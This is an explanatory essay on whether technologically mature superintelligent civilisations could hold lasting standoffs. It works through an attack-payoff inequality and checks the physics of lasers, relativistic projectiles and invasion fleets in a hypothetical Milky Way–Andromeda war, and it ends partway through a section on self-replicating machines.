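# Technological Maturity and Stable Standoffs Between Superintelligent Agents

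## What technological maturity is and what a lasting standoff requires

Technological maturity is the state of a civilisation that has developed nearly all the capabilities that physics permits, so no important invention remains that could surprise a rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes it as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Some writers on the far future argue that once several superintelligent agents had reached this state, none could profitably conquer another. Rivals with quite different aims might then coexist for as long as the universe supported them, without a common ruler or much trust. This would be a standoff, a lasting peace in which each side could harm the other but none would gain by attacking.

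A superintelligent agent far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field and acts on goals, either its own or those of the people it serves. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) similarly defines artificial superintelligence as AI that greatly surpasses humans at almost every cognitive task. Whose goals the agent has matters little for questions of conquest, since matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose.

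There might be only one such agent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, distinguish a unipolar outcome, in which a single superintelligence shapes the future, from a multipolar one, in which several do and none can overrule the rest. The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls roughly the same two outcomes "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism" in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*.

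The usual name for the unipolar case, "singleton", comes from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop.

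Bostrom allowed that many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. A world government on Earth would not count as a singleton, however, while independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. The standoff argument is about the cases in between, where powers can see, signal and attack each other but have nothing to gain by attacking.

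### What maturity removes and what it leaves

New inventions can upset a peace between rivals. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom gives the example of a military technology that triggers an arms race in which whoever strikes first has a decisive advantage. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes how a state with a technological lead might become able to disable other countries' armed forces, including their nuclear arsenals, with minimal retaliation. That would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete domination. According to the essay, a period in which groups can gain this advantage cannot last long, because it is implausible that several groups would each hold it at different times without any of them using it to entrench itself.

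Expecting an invention can be enough to upset a standoff, because a state that is safe today but expects its rival to be far ahead in ten years has a reason to attack now.

At maturity both problems should fade. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI forecasting and catastrophic risks, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that no civilisation can have a technological revolution every ten years for a million years, because progress slows as it nears physical limits. He expects the fastest phase of growth, when doubling times keep shrinking, to end very quickly. Daniel Eth applied this idea to rivalry in a 2023 comment on *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*. Eth wrote that if humanity reached technological maturity before Mars had a self-sufficient colony, the two planets' technology would presumably not diverge much, because it would hardly advance further.

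A good deal stays unequal all the same:

- Size. Two mature powers have the same designs available, but one may hold a single star and the other a hundred million.
- Growth. Settlement can continue long after invention has stopped, and a power with more unclaimed matter nearby will grow faster. The balance between rivals can therefore keep shifting.
- Information. Knowing every weapon that physics allows does not tell a power which ones its rival has built, how many, or where they are. It does not reveal the rival's intentions either.

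Maturity is also hard to recognise. Nobody has a complete list of possible inventions, so a power that has found nothing new for ten thousand years can still suspect that a rival has. The standoff argument allows for some of this doubt, but it requires every side to think an undiscovered weapon is too unlikely to be worth starting a war over.

### The strong claim and the weak one

The strong form of the claim about standoffs is that nobody can gain by attacking any prepared power, whatever the sizes of the two sides and the distance between them. The weak form covers only some powers at some distances. For example, it might apply to two evenly matched galaxies but not to two neighbouring stars.

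If the strong form is true, every power that survives to maturity and is prepared by then can expect to keep what it has. The weak form allows a great deal of war. Rivals within a galaxy might fight until one power held all of it, and a standoff with the next galaxy would begin only then.

The strong form depends heavily on the word "prepared", because a civilisation can have mature technology and still leave everything it values where an enemy can easily hit it. Rob Wiblin, retelling Millidge's argument for a general audience, stresses that the defender's advantage depends on the defender being spread out and watchful as well as technologically mature. But if "prepared" simply means "ready enough to be safe", the strong form is true by definition. To be informative, it has to specify what share of its resources a power must devote to defence before attacking it is no longer worthwhile.

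That price depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each unit of a defender's spending. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* gives examples: mountains favour defence, open ground favours offence, and the machine gun, on one common account, made the trenches of the First World War favour defence. Conditions are defence-dominant when the attacker must spend far more than the defender to succeed.

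Strong defences discourage attack by making it likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of harm in return. It requires a second strike, meaning retaliation by forces that survived the first attack. A power with almost no ability to stop missiles might still be safe because it could fire its own in response.

### The attack condition

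A single inequality can hold all of these considerations. Attack pays only if

pV − K − qL > B

where

- p is the chance that the attack succeeds
- V is the value of what the attacker would seize
- K is the cost of attacking
- q is the chance of effective retaliation
- L is the loss that retaliation would cause
- B is what the attacker could gain by bargaining instead.

Suppose two powers each have resources worth 100. One considers attacking the other, and success would give it all of the other's resources, so V is 100. It estimates that the attack has a 0.6 chance of success and that the war would consume resources worth 20. There is a one-in-ten chance of retaliation that would destroy all the attacker's resources, so q is 0.1 and L is 100. The attacker could get 10 without a war by making demands and bargaining. The left side is 60 − 20 − 10 = 30, which is greater than 10, so attacking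 is better for it than bargaining.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. We can still use them to work out how much each term would have to change, with the others held fixed, before the attack was no longer worthwhile.

| Term | Starting value | Attack stops paying at | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | 0.4 or less | Dispersal, hiding, interception; cryptography that blocks attacks through computers |
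| V | 100 | about 67 or less | A defender that uses up or wrecks its resources before the attacker can take them |
| K | 20 | 40 or more | Distance, and the energy needed to cross it; heavier defences |
| q | 0.1 | 0.3 or more | Forces that survive a first strike; third parties willing to punish |
| L | 100 | 300 or more | Weapons that would destroy both sides |
| B | 10 | 30 or more | Agreements that each side can trust the other to keep |

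The figure for L exceeds the 100 that the attacker owns. If retaliation has just a one-in-ten chance of working, the threat of destroying everything the attacker currently has will deter it only if it values its survival at well above its present possessions, say because it expects billions of years of growth. In this example, a defender would usually do better to increase the chance that retaliation works than the damage it would do.

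Small changes to several terms can also be enough together. With p at 0.5, K at 25 and q at 0.15, the left side falls to 10 and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

The offence-defence balance determines how much a defender must spend to raise the cost term K. At a ratio of ten to one, raising K from zero to 40 by defences alone takes 4% of what the defender owns, which looks like an ordinary military budget. At one to one it takes 40%, which would be a crushing burden, and a power carrying it might be tempted to risk war instead.

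Being larger does not by itself make an attack profitable. A rival a hundred times larger can easily spare the 40 that a war uses up, but the prize is still worth no more than 100. But a large attacker can probably overwhelm defences that would stop an equal, which raises p, and a small victim may have little hope of hurting it in return, which lowers q and L.

The condition assumes the attacker is indifferent to risk, so a certain gain of 30 counts the same as a 50% chance of gaining 60. It also measures value by the attacker's own preferences, so an attacker that counts its victim's destruction as a gain in itself has a higher V than one that only wants raw materials.

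Fear affects the other side of the inequality. If a power expects its rival to strike first, peace is worth less to it, and B can fall below zero. Attacking might then be the better choice even at an expected loss. The most direct reason maturity could matter is that it removes one common source of this fear, the prospect of a rival's next invention.

### What "lasting" adds

A standoff can hold for a century and still break down later. For it to last, the condition has to fail for every possible pair of attacker and victim, and ten independent powers make ninety such pairs. The condition also has to keep failing as the powers grow and change.

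Low odds of war are not enough to make a standoff last over very long periods. If the chance of a war that permanently destroys the arrangement is one in a thousand per century, the standoff has about a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 years and roughly a one in 22,000 chance of surviving a million years. Shulman made the general point in the same interview that a society can keep changing for an extraordinarily long time only if it never enters a state it cannot come back from, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

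This is more urgent for minds that think fast. Shulman considered a civilisation that has a catastrophic war every thousand years, as its members experience time. If they thought a thousand times as fast as humans, they would have one such war every calendar year, and at a million times human speed they would have one about every nine hours. Shulman took this partly as grounds for hope, since people who face such a risk within the year have a strong motive to set up institutions that rule it out.

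But if those institutions became strong enough, the world might no longer be multipolar. Bostrom counted even a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton if it guided behaviour closely enough to coordinate a whole society towards common goals. A treaty organisation with its own inspectors and fleet might also qualify, though a bare rule against conquest probably would not.

### Where the idea comes from

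K. Eric Drexler, who popularised molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), proposed an early form of defence by advanced technology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler worried that tiny machines could copy themselves and spread out of control. Part of his answer was "active shields", automated defences that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy germs. Such shields are a form of deterrence by denial and do not threaten anyone who does not attack.

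Bostrom cited Drexler's book in 2005 when discussing a different prospect from a standoff, in which an agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up, and so become a singleton. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international bodies. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection might help a singleton form, while wide use of cryptography might hinder it. None of this strictly contradicts the standoff claim, because if mature defences are very strong, a leader would just have to turn its lead into domination before its rivals mature.

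Millidge approached the subject through warfare. *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017) considers a single solar system in which the main weapon is a fast-moving rock. Planets would be doomed in the opening stage of any war, and a secret launch aimed at every enemy habitat at once could wipe out most of an opponent. Millidge still thought war very unlikely, because unclaimed material would be plentiful and hostile powers would probably deter each other by the threat of mutual destruction. In this scenario p is very high, and defence contributes little to peace. Millidge assumed human planners, but added that superintelligence would probably arrive first, with unknowable results.

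By November 2025 Millidge had moved to a much larger scale and a different reason for peace. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* describes a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each home to a civilisation that uses most of its galaxy's energy (Kardashev III, or K3). Both have mature technology, and neither can travel faster than light. Because of the distance, the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, and more than it could expect to gain. Peace now depends mostly on low p and high K. The essay makes exceptions for an attacker driven by ideology and for a victim too young to have prepared.

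This argument supports the weak form. It concerns two equally capable and equally paranoid civilisations of roughly equal size, so it does not by itself show that a small power would be safe near a much larger one.

Opinions vary widely. Millidge is fairly confident about the conclusion, but warns that the essay is not by a physicist and may be wrong in places. Shulman thinks distance would seem to help the defender, but declines to give an answer because too many other factors are in play. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has expressed surprise at how often people say they are confident that space warfare favours defence. *Colder Wars* takes nearly the opposite view to Millidge's, arguing that mutual assured destruction will not work in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are close to certain. They disagree partly because they focus on different terms of the inequality. *Colder Wars* doubts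 that the threat of retaliation would restrain anyone, whereas Millidge's galaxies are safe mainly because an attack would fail or take too many resources, and if p is low enough, the defender does not need to retaliate.

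## How distance and the speed of light help a defender

Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* considers a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light years apart and have resources within a factor of ten of each other. It covers three kinds of weapon: laser beams, invasion fleets and relativistic projectiles, which are objects sent at a large fraction of the speed of light to destroy by impact. It leaves out hacking, spying and propaganda.

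Wiblin's account for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, follows the essay closely and shares some of its arithmetic errors, so it adds little independent support. But most of the physics is simple enough to check.

### Lasers

A mature civilisation could surround each of its stars with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of structures that collects nearly all the star's light. Part of the swarm could serve as a phased array, in which many lasers stay in step to act as one very wide laser. Millidge supposes that arrays all over a galaxy aim at the same spot with a combined power of 10^35 watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. The target gets no warning, because the beam arrives with the first light that could reveal it.

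Blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10^32 joules, which this beam would deliver in roughly two milliseconds. Millidge gives ten microseconds and Wiblin "a few microseconds", both hundreds of times too short. The mistake hardly matters, since even the Sun alone puts out that much energy in about a week.

A more serious problem is that beams spread. However good the optics, a beam of wavelength λ from an array of width D will have widened, after a distance L, to a spot with a radius of about

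r = 1.22 λL/D

The table shows this for a wavelength of one micrometre and the distance to Andromeda. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km.

| Width of the array | Radius of the spot after 2.5 million light years |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 190 AU |
| 1,000 km | 0.2 AU |
| 4.5 million km | 6,400 km, the radius of the Earth |
| 96 million km (0.6 AU) | 300 km |

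Millidge proposes hitting targets a few hundred kilometres in size with arrays thousands of kilometres across, but their beams would be thousands of times too wide. He gets the physics right for telescopes, which obey the same formula, in the same essay, where he says an instrument would have to be about 100 AU wide to make out a one-kilometre detail in Andromeda.

The correct width for the laser is about 0.6 AU, which is far larger than any planet but still fits inside the infrastructure that Millidge assumes, since a Dyson sphere at the Earth's distance from its star would be 2 AU across. Thomas, LeBaron and colleagues (2025) use a nearly identical formula in *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search for Directed Intelligence*, their search for alien laser signals from Andromeda. For an array 100 million km wide, the formula gives a spot just under 500 km across.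 The lasers would have to stay in step to within a fraction of a micrometre across the whole array. Nobody knows how to do this, though no known law of physics forbids it.

Other writers have made the opposite mistake and underestimated how tightly beams can focus. An anonymous critique of Millidge, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, puts the necessary array width at 10^14 to 10^15 metres, but arrays that large would produce spots only 30 to 300 metres in radius. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) concludes that beams are useless as weapons between galaxies, but it bases this on an array just one kilometre wide and a spot three light years across, a thousand times larger than the formula gives. *Interstellar communication. X. The colors of optical SETI* (2018) gives the correct spot size for the same case, about 200 AU.

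Dust along the way blocks more of the beam than Millidge allows. The essay puts the share of power that arrives at 99.9%, while *Interstellar communication. X. The colors of optical SETI* puts it at over 75%. Adding Thomas and colleagues' allowance for dust in Andromeda's central region could reduce it to a little over half, a loss that an attacker could easily tolerate.

Distance helps protect a defender by making it harder to aim at. An attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it would have to predict a target's position five million years ahead. Thomas and colleagues point out that even a signalling beam requires detailed knowledge of how the stars move and of how gravity bends light at very small angles. They follow the method in Lubin's *The Search for Directed Intelligence* (2016),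 which left out the bending because it needed a more sophisticated simulation.

A beam this powerful does not need to be aimed precisely if its target stays near a star. Suppose the attacker could predict the star's position only to within 1,000 AU, which requires knowing its average velocity to about one metre per second. A beam wide enough to cover that uncertainty would still be about a thousand times as intense as sunlight on the Earth, and planets and Dyson spheres would not survive that for long.

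Habitats that move at random are much safer. If a habitat changed its velocity by 1 km/s just after the light that the attacker saw had left it, it could be up to 17 light years from its expected position when the beam arrived. The change would take only about 500,000 joules per kilogram of habitat, around a billionth of the energy that a kilogram of fusion fuel would release.

To be sure of hitting that habitat, the attacker would have to cover a disc 17 light years in radius. Only the area matters, not the volume, because a beam burns everything along its line. Spread over the disc, 10^35 watts comes to 1.3 watts per square metre, about a thousandth of the intensity of sunlight at the Earth.

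The attacker could instead avoid diluting the beam by keeping it narrow and sweeping it across the galaxy. Vaporising a layer of rock one metre thick takes roughly 3 × 10^10 joules per square metre. The beam would need nearly seven billion years to do that across the whole face of a galaxy 100,000 light years wide. If habitats were spread evenly and a metre of rock protected them until the beam had burned through it, the defender would lose about one in seven billion habitats each year, and it could surely rebuild faster. Even a beam a hundred times as powerful would destroy only one in 70 million a year.

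### Relativistic projectiles

A moving object carries kinetic energy of (γ − 1)c² per kilogram, where γ = 1/√(1 − β²) and β is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light, c. At 0.9c, γ is 2.29 and each kilogram carries 1.2 × 10^17 joules, equivalent to about 28 megatons of TNT. The attacker has to supply all of this energy at launch and permanently loses the material it sends.

Neither energy nor mass would limit a galaxy-scale civilisation much. Millidge mentions trillions or quintillions of projectiles. Launching a quintillion one-tonne projectiles would use about 20 minutes of output from a 10^35-watt supply, if the launchers wasted no energy. Together, the projectiles would have 1% to 2% of the Moon's mass.

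Projectiles are worth the resources they require because they can correct their aim. In the last ten thousand to a hundred thousand years of flight, a projectile with its own sensors could survey the defender's galaxy, choose a target and steer towards it with small thrusters. Random motion, which makes a habitat hard to hit with a laser, therefore protects it much less against projectiles.

Unlike a beam, a projectile can be seen coming. If the defender first sees it at a distance d, it arrives later than its own light by

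(d/c)(1/β − 1)

| Distance at which the defender first sees it | Warning at 0.9c | Warning at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years (at launch) | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 50,000 light years | 5,600 years | 500 years |
| 1 light year | 41 days | 3.7 days |
| 1 light-hour | 400 seconds | 36 seconds |

Millidge and Wiblin give a similar figure, 250,000 years, for a launch at 0.9c. But the times in the table vary so widely that the outcome depends on how soon the defender notices the launch.

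The defender might well miss the launch. Millidge concedes that an attacker could hide launches among its ordinary industrial activity. The defender would also have few chances to detect the projectile during the long crossing, because a projectile in nearly empty space stays cold. *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (Hoang and Loeb, 2020) calculates how hot an object gets as it moves through gas at high speed. Its formula is for slower objects, so it is only rough at 0.9c. It gives about 800 kelvin, hot enough to glow faintly red, in interstellar gas with one atom per cubic centimetre, and about 14 kelvin in gas ten million times thinner, like that between galaxies.

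Hoang and Loeb estimate that the James Webb Space Telescope could see an object about 400 metres across, moving at 0.1c or more, from 100 AU away. At 0.9c, the object would arrive about an hour and a half after the defender first saw it at that distance. With a telescope a million times as sensitive, the defender could see a thousand times farther and would have about two months' warning.

A defender may be able to spot projectiles earlier. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) describes how a fast craft would scatter the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills all of space, into a pattern that no known natural object is likely to produce. This would also work between galaxies, but the paper does not give the distance at which the pattern could be detected. A defender can therefore reasonably expect to see projectiles once they reach the gas of its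 own galaxy, but it can be much less sure of seeing them hundreds of thousands of years ahead.

Interstellar dust would also help the defender by wearing away an attacker's craft. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) calculated that a craft travelling at 0.2c would lose about half a millimetre of its surface to dust by the time it had swept through 3 × 10^17 hydrogen atoms per square centimetre and the dust that normally accompanies them. A flight of 1,000 light years through typical interstellar gas would sweep up some 3,000 times as much. If the wear grew in proportion, the craft would lose about a metre and a half. At 0.9c, each grain would strike with around 60 times as much energy as at 0.2c.

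Millidge proposes adding "minefields" of thin dust along the likely lines of approach. The dust would damage projectiles and make them flare up where the defender could see them.

A plain lump of rock could be thick enough to withstand the wear, but a guided projectile also has to protect its sensors. According to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), a craft might need a thick, massive front shield, which would be its most vulnerable part. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (Millidge, 2026) estimates that a peaceful probe at 0.9c needs 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and supporting systems for each tonne of payload, and that hitting a one-gram clump would be catastrophic. Millidge would send 100 or 1,000 probes to each galaxy to allow for losses, though many of those trips are thousands of times longer than the one from Andromeda.

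This later essay weakens the earlier one's description of projectiles as "basically pure slugs", because projectiles that home in on moving habitats need electronics and thrusters that still work after nearly three million years.

### Making a projectile miss

A defender does not have to stop a projectile, only to push it off course. Suppose a laser station beside its path fires when the projectile is one light-hour from its target. At 0.9c it will arrive in 4,000 seconds, and to miss by 100 km it needs a sideways speed of 25 metres per second. If the station pushes with nothing but the pressure of light, the energy that has to land on the projectile, as a share of the projectile's own kinetic energy, is

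(γ/(γ − 1)) × (Δv/c)

where Δv is the sideways speed. This comes to about one part in seven million, whatever the projectile weighs. For one tonne, the station has to land 1.7 × 10^13 joules, against the 1.2 × 10^20 that the attacker spent. The true cost would probably be lower still, because so much light would boil the surface and the escaping vapour would push much harder than the light.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* raises the objection that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take around 10^20 joules. Even if that figure is right, it is less than a millionth of the energy such a projectile carries.

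All of this assumes that the laser light hits the projectile, but a projectile can swerve. Suppose it accelerates in random directions at one metre per second squared, a tenth of the Earth's gravity. The operators of a laser at the target see the projectile as it was an hour earlier. By the time the beam reaches it, the projectile could be 7,000 km from where they expected it. Nearly all the beam's energy would miss, and deflecting the projectile this way would take far more energy than launching it.

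Stations near the path do much better. From one light-second away, the error is about two metres, and the station has to fire only about three millionths of a one-tonne rock's energy, including the light that misses. At ten light-seconds, the error grows to 200 metres and the energy needed to about 3% of the rock's, which still favours the defender by roughly thirty to one.

But surrounding a single habitat with a shell of stations one light-hour out would take at least 50 million stations if every possible path had to pass within a light-second of one, or half a million if it had to pass within ten light-seconds. Many habitats could share a shell, but bringing them together would undo some of the dispersal that protects them from lasers.

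An attacking projectile uses up propellant when it swerves, and swerving at this rate for one day takes as much as changing its speed by 86 km/s. It can therefore swerve this way only near the end of its flight, whereas a laser station powered by a star can fire indefinitely. The projectile must also correct its course after each push, which it cannot do once the defender has blinded its sensors.

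Millidge's attacker tries to overwhelm the defences. Waves of projectiles and decoys arrive together from many directions, and the projectiles break up into smaller warheads near their targets. Laser beams strike the defender's sensors and industry at the same moment. To arrive with the beams, projectiles travelling at 0.9c would have to leave 278,000 years before them, so the attacker's surprise depends on keeping the launches secret for that long.

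The attacker would also have to wait five million years after firing its first beams to learn what they had hit. Until then, it would have to keep sending waves without knowing whether the first had worked.

The argument that a defender can deflect projectiles using few resources is weaker than the argument that it can evade lasers by moving randomly. The defender's advantage against projectiles depends on where its stations are and how many projectiles arrive at once, and nobody has modelled a large projectile attack in detail.

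### Invasion fleets

An attacker that wants to own the other galaxy has to send something that can stop there. It can use lasers or magnetic launchers at home to get its ships up to speed, but nobody at the other end will help them brake. If a ship brakes with rockets, the ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterwards is

exp(artanh(β)/u)

where u is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust as a fraction of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, used this to plan peaceful settlement of other galaxies by self-copying machines weighing just 30 grams each. With fusion rockets, a craft would need a mass of about 20 kg to stop one such machine from 0.5c, nearly 14 tonnes from 0.8c and more than a billion tonnes from 0.99c. Antimatter rockets would bring the last figure down to 3.2 kg.

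Wiblin says slowing down takes roughly as much equipment as speeding up. With fusion rockets at 0.8c, the equipment for slowing down is about 450,000 times the payload.

These numbers are also uncertain because the fuel needed is extremely sensitive to exhaust speed. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe’s Mass* warns that Armstrong and Sandberg may have assumed exhaust speeds that real rockets could not reach. If the exhaust of their fusion rocket were 10% slower, stopping from 0.8c would take more than four times the mass.

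Slower ships need less fuel but give far more warning. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) puts the top speed of ships that carry their own fuel at around 0.1c unless they use antimatter. At that speed the crossing takes 25 million years, and a defender that saw the launch would have 22.5 million years to prepare.

Ships might not need any braking fuel, because a magnetic sail could slow them by dragging on the thin gas and magnetic field of the target galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg mention this option but leave it out of their estimates to be cautious. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* treats sails that use starlight and magnetic fields to brake from 0.01c as realistic. At that speed, the trip from Andromeda takes 250 million years.

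Any method of braking is hard to hide from a defender that is looking for it. A rocket has to point its exhaust at the galaxy it is approaching, and a magnetic sail heats the gas around it. Millidge expects a large fleet to take thousands of years to slow down. Each kilogram that brakes from 0.9c over 1,000 years has to shed energy at an average rate of almost four megawatts.

The invaders then have to fight a civilisation that has all its industry nearby. Help from home is millions of years away, while the defender can move supplies between its own stars in decades or centuries. In Millidge's scenario, the attacker therefore sends ships only after a long bombardment. These ships are small machines that would hide in the wreckage and build copies of themselves.

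### What the defender gives up

Millidge's defender moves its industry and its minds away from the stars. It extracts hydrogen from the stars and divides it among billions of habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years. Anything large changes its orbit at random every few thousand years. Around the habitats, the defender builds overlapping networks of sensors and laser stations, some far outside the galaxy. It also keeps spare factories switched off on obscure orbits, copies of its minds in many places, and forces for striking back.

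One further suggestion, sheltering behind a black hole, looks unsafe. A black hole's gravity bends passing light towards a focus on the far side, so a skilled attacker might even be able to use the hole as a lens.

Millidge thinks a prepared civilisation could survive a war using a fairly small share of its resources. However, dispersal slows a mind down even if nobody ever attacks, because its parts have to exchange signals and no signal is faster than light. A signal can cross a mind the size of the Earth in about a twenty-fifth of a second, but it needs more than eight minutes to cross a mind 1 AU wide. The defender therefore has to give up speed to make its minds harder to kill.

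A defender cannot wait for warning of an attack before dispersing, because a laser gives none. Laser arrays are no sign of an attack either, since a peaceful civilisation might build the same ones to send power between stars. If any neighbour might be hostile, the defender has to stay dispersed all the time, and a fair account of the offence-defence balance would count the resources this takes along with the energy spent on shooting.

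### What depends on equal and prepared opponents

The corrections to Millidge's numbers don't reverse the conclusion for two equally matched, fully prepared galaxies. Lasers need much wider arrays than the essay says. They remain deadly to anything that stays near a star, but scattered habitats that move randomly could outlast them. Projectiles are more dangerous than lasers to such a defender, and how well it copes with them depends on how densely it has built its defences.

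The defender's margin shrinks quickly at shorter range. If rival powers occupy neighbouring stars ten light years apart, the attacker has to predict only 20 years ahead, and a habitat that changes its velocity by 1 km/s ends up about 4 AU from its expected position. With the output of one Sun-like star, the attacker could vaporise a metre of rock from everything within that radius in about three years. A projectile at 0.9c would give 13 months' warning at most. Millidge accepts that attack and defence are much more evenly balanced at this scale but thinks the defender keeps a small advantage, though the essay gives no numbers to support this.

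Preparation matters even more, and it is slow. Building a civilisation across a galaxy 100,000 light years wide would take at least tens of thousands of years, and probably much longer. Throughout that time, part of the civilisation would be an easy target for any neighbour that had finished earlier.

The deflection figures also give a rough idea of how much a defender would need to put into its defences to be safe from a larger rival. Suppose an attacker needs 30 times the resources that the defender put into its defences to overwhelm them, roughly the ratio for a swerving projectile and a station ten light-seconds away. If the defender has put in 1% of what it owns, a successful attack uses resources equal to 30% of the most the attacker could seize, which a much larger rival could easily spare. If the defender has put in 4%, the attack uses more resources than the attacker could seize,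 however large the attacker is.

The ratio of 30 is only an illustration, because it comes from a single projectile and one convenient spacing of stations. It would probably be lower against a much larger attacker, which could concentrate its projectiles on one region and overwhelm the stations there. If the ratio fell to five, the defender would have to devote 20% of its resources to defense before conquest stopped being worthwhile for the attacker.

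## When attack could still pay

Two evenly matched galaxies are close to the best case for a defender. Anders Sandberg, who worked with Armstrong on plans for settling other galaxies, thinks the danger of war rises and falls as distances grow. He said in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, that war "looks unlikely on some size scales but not on others".

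### Dangerous and safe distances

Sandberg thinks orbit around a planet is dangerous because everything there is close together and moves very fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are a constant threat. A base on Mars is much safer from an enemy on Earth, because a missile would take months to arrive and the base could move away in that time. But once powers can travel easily between stars, each star system is within reach again, and Sandberg thinks several warring parties would find it hard to share one. At the scale of a galaxy, a war might again take too long to set up. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe carries regions apart until no signal can pass between them. He says much of this is very unclear and depends partly on physics.

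Analysts already disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in orbit. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that attackers have a built-in advantage in space because defenders are easy to see, far from their supply bases and unable to fortify their positions. Inkstick argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage to the defender. Kleitz's point about supply bases would not apply to a civilisation that lives where it fights, but the point about visibility might.

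A star system is dangerous mainly because dodging takes so much fuel there. Suppose an enemy laser is one AU from a habitat one kilometre wide. Light takes about 1,000 seconds to travel from the habitat to the laser and back, and the habitat has to move by about its own width in that time to avoid the beam. This requires a constant acceleration of two millimetres per second squared in unpredictable directions, which adds up to 63 km/s of velocity changes every year. Against an attacker in Andromeda, a single change of 1 km/s was enough to hide a habitat somewhere in a disc 17 light years in radius.

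Asteroids are an exception. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* argues that bombardment favours the defender because aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one. An attacker has to put it on one of the few paths that hit the planet, while a defender can push it onto any path that misses.

Even if the defender keeps a small advantage at this range, as Millidge expects, it may still fare badly. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that still happen are large. When offence has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quicker and less destructive.

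### Targets that cannot dodge

Millidge's defender survives by moving away from its stars, but collectors that run on starlight have to stay close to them. Sunlight at 1,000 AU is a million times weaker than at Earth, so a habitat there would need a million times the collecting area to gather the same power. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* describes Dyson swarms and other fixed structures as easy targets, although it expects the defender to have the overall advantage. If the most productive structures are also the easiest to destroy, a power that wants to be safe has to do without them, and the output it loses won't appear in its military budget.

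Wiblin says that mobile habitats are "somewhat less energy efficient" than Dyson spheres, but gives no figure. The loss could be large because the habitats are supposed to run on fusion. Shulman says in the podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that hydrogen fusion is exceedingly hard outside a star. Even at the centre of the Sun, a cubic metre of gas produces less than 300 watts. Nobody knows how to build a compact reactor that burns ordinary hydrogen.

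Sandberg's favourite power source, matter spiralling into a rapidly spinning black hole, would widen the gap. This process releases as much as 40% of the matter's mass as energy, which a surrounding swarm could collect, while fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7%. But a black hole left by a dead star has several times the mass of the Sun, so a power station built around one can hardly move to avoid an attack. A defender that relied on fusion instead could get up to 98% less energy from the same matter.

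Defenders could make a star harder to hit from another galaxy by moving it. If a swarm around a Sun-like star radiated all its waste heat into one half of the sky, the recoil could in principle shift the star by about 0.4 light years in five million years. If the 10^35-watt beam from Andromeda were spread over the whole area the star could have reached, it would be only one and a half times as strong as sunlight on the Earth. The attacker could sweep a narrow beam across the area instead, but burning through a metre of rock would take about half a year per star, and the galaxy has at least 100 billion stars.

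None of this helps against a neighbour ten light years away, because the same recoil moves the star only about 60 km in the 20 years that the enemy has to predict. It also doesn't help against projectiles that can steer.

Giving up output to stay dispersed also raises the value of conquest. Suppose two equal powers could each produce 100, but each gives up 30 to stay dispersed. If one conquers the other and has no other rival in range, it can return to efficient structures everywhere. It gains the 100 it seized and the 30 it had been giving up, so V in the attack condition is 130. A reliable peace agreement could free that 30 without a war, which would raise B too.

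### Machines that grow after they arrive

An attacker that lacks the resources to send an army across space could send a machine that builds one. Wiblin describes self-replicating machines inside the defender's galaxy as the attacker's "long game", because they could operate with much shorter delays than weapons fired from home. A 30-gram machine, the size that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, needs only 45 doublings to become a billion tonnes of machines. This makes K very small, and p then depends on how soon the defender finds the machines.

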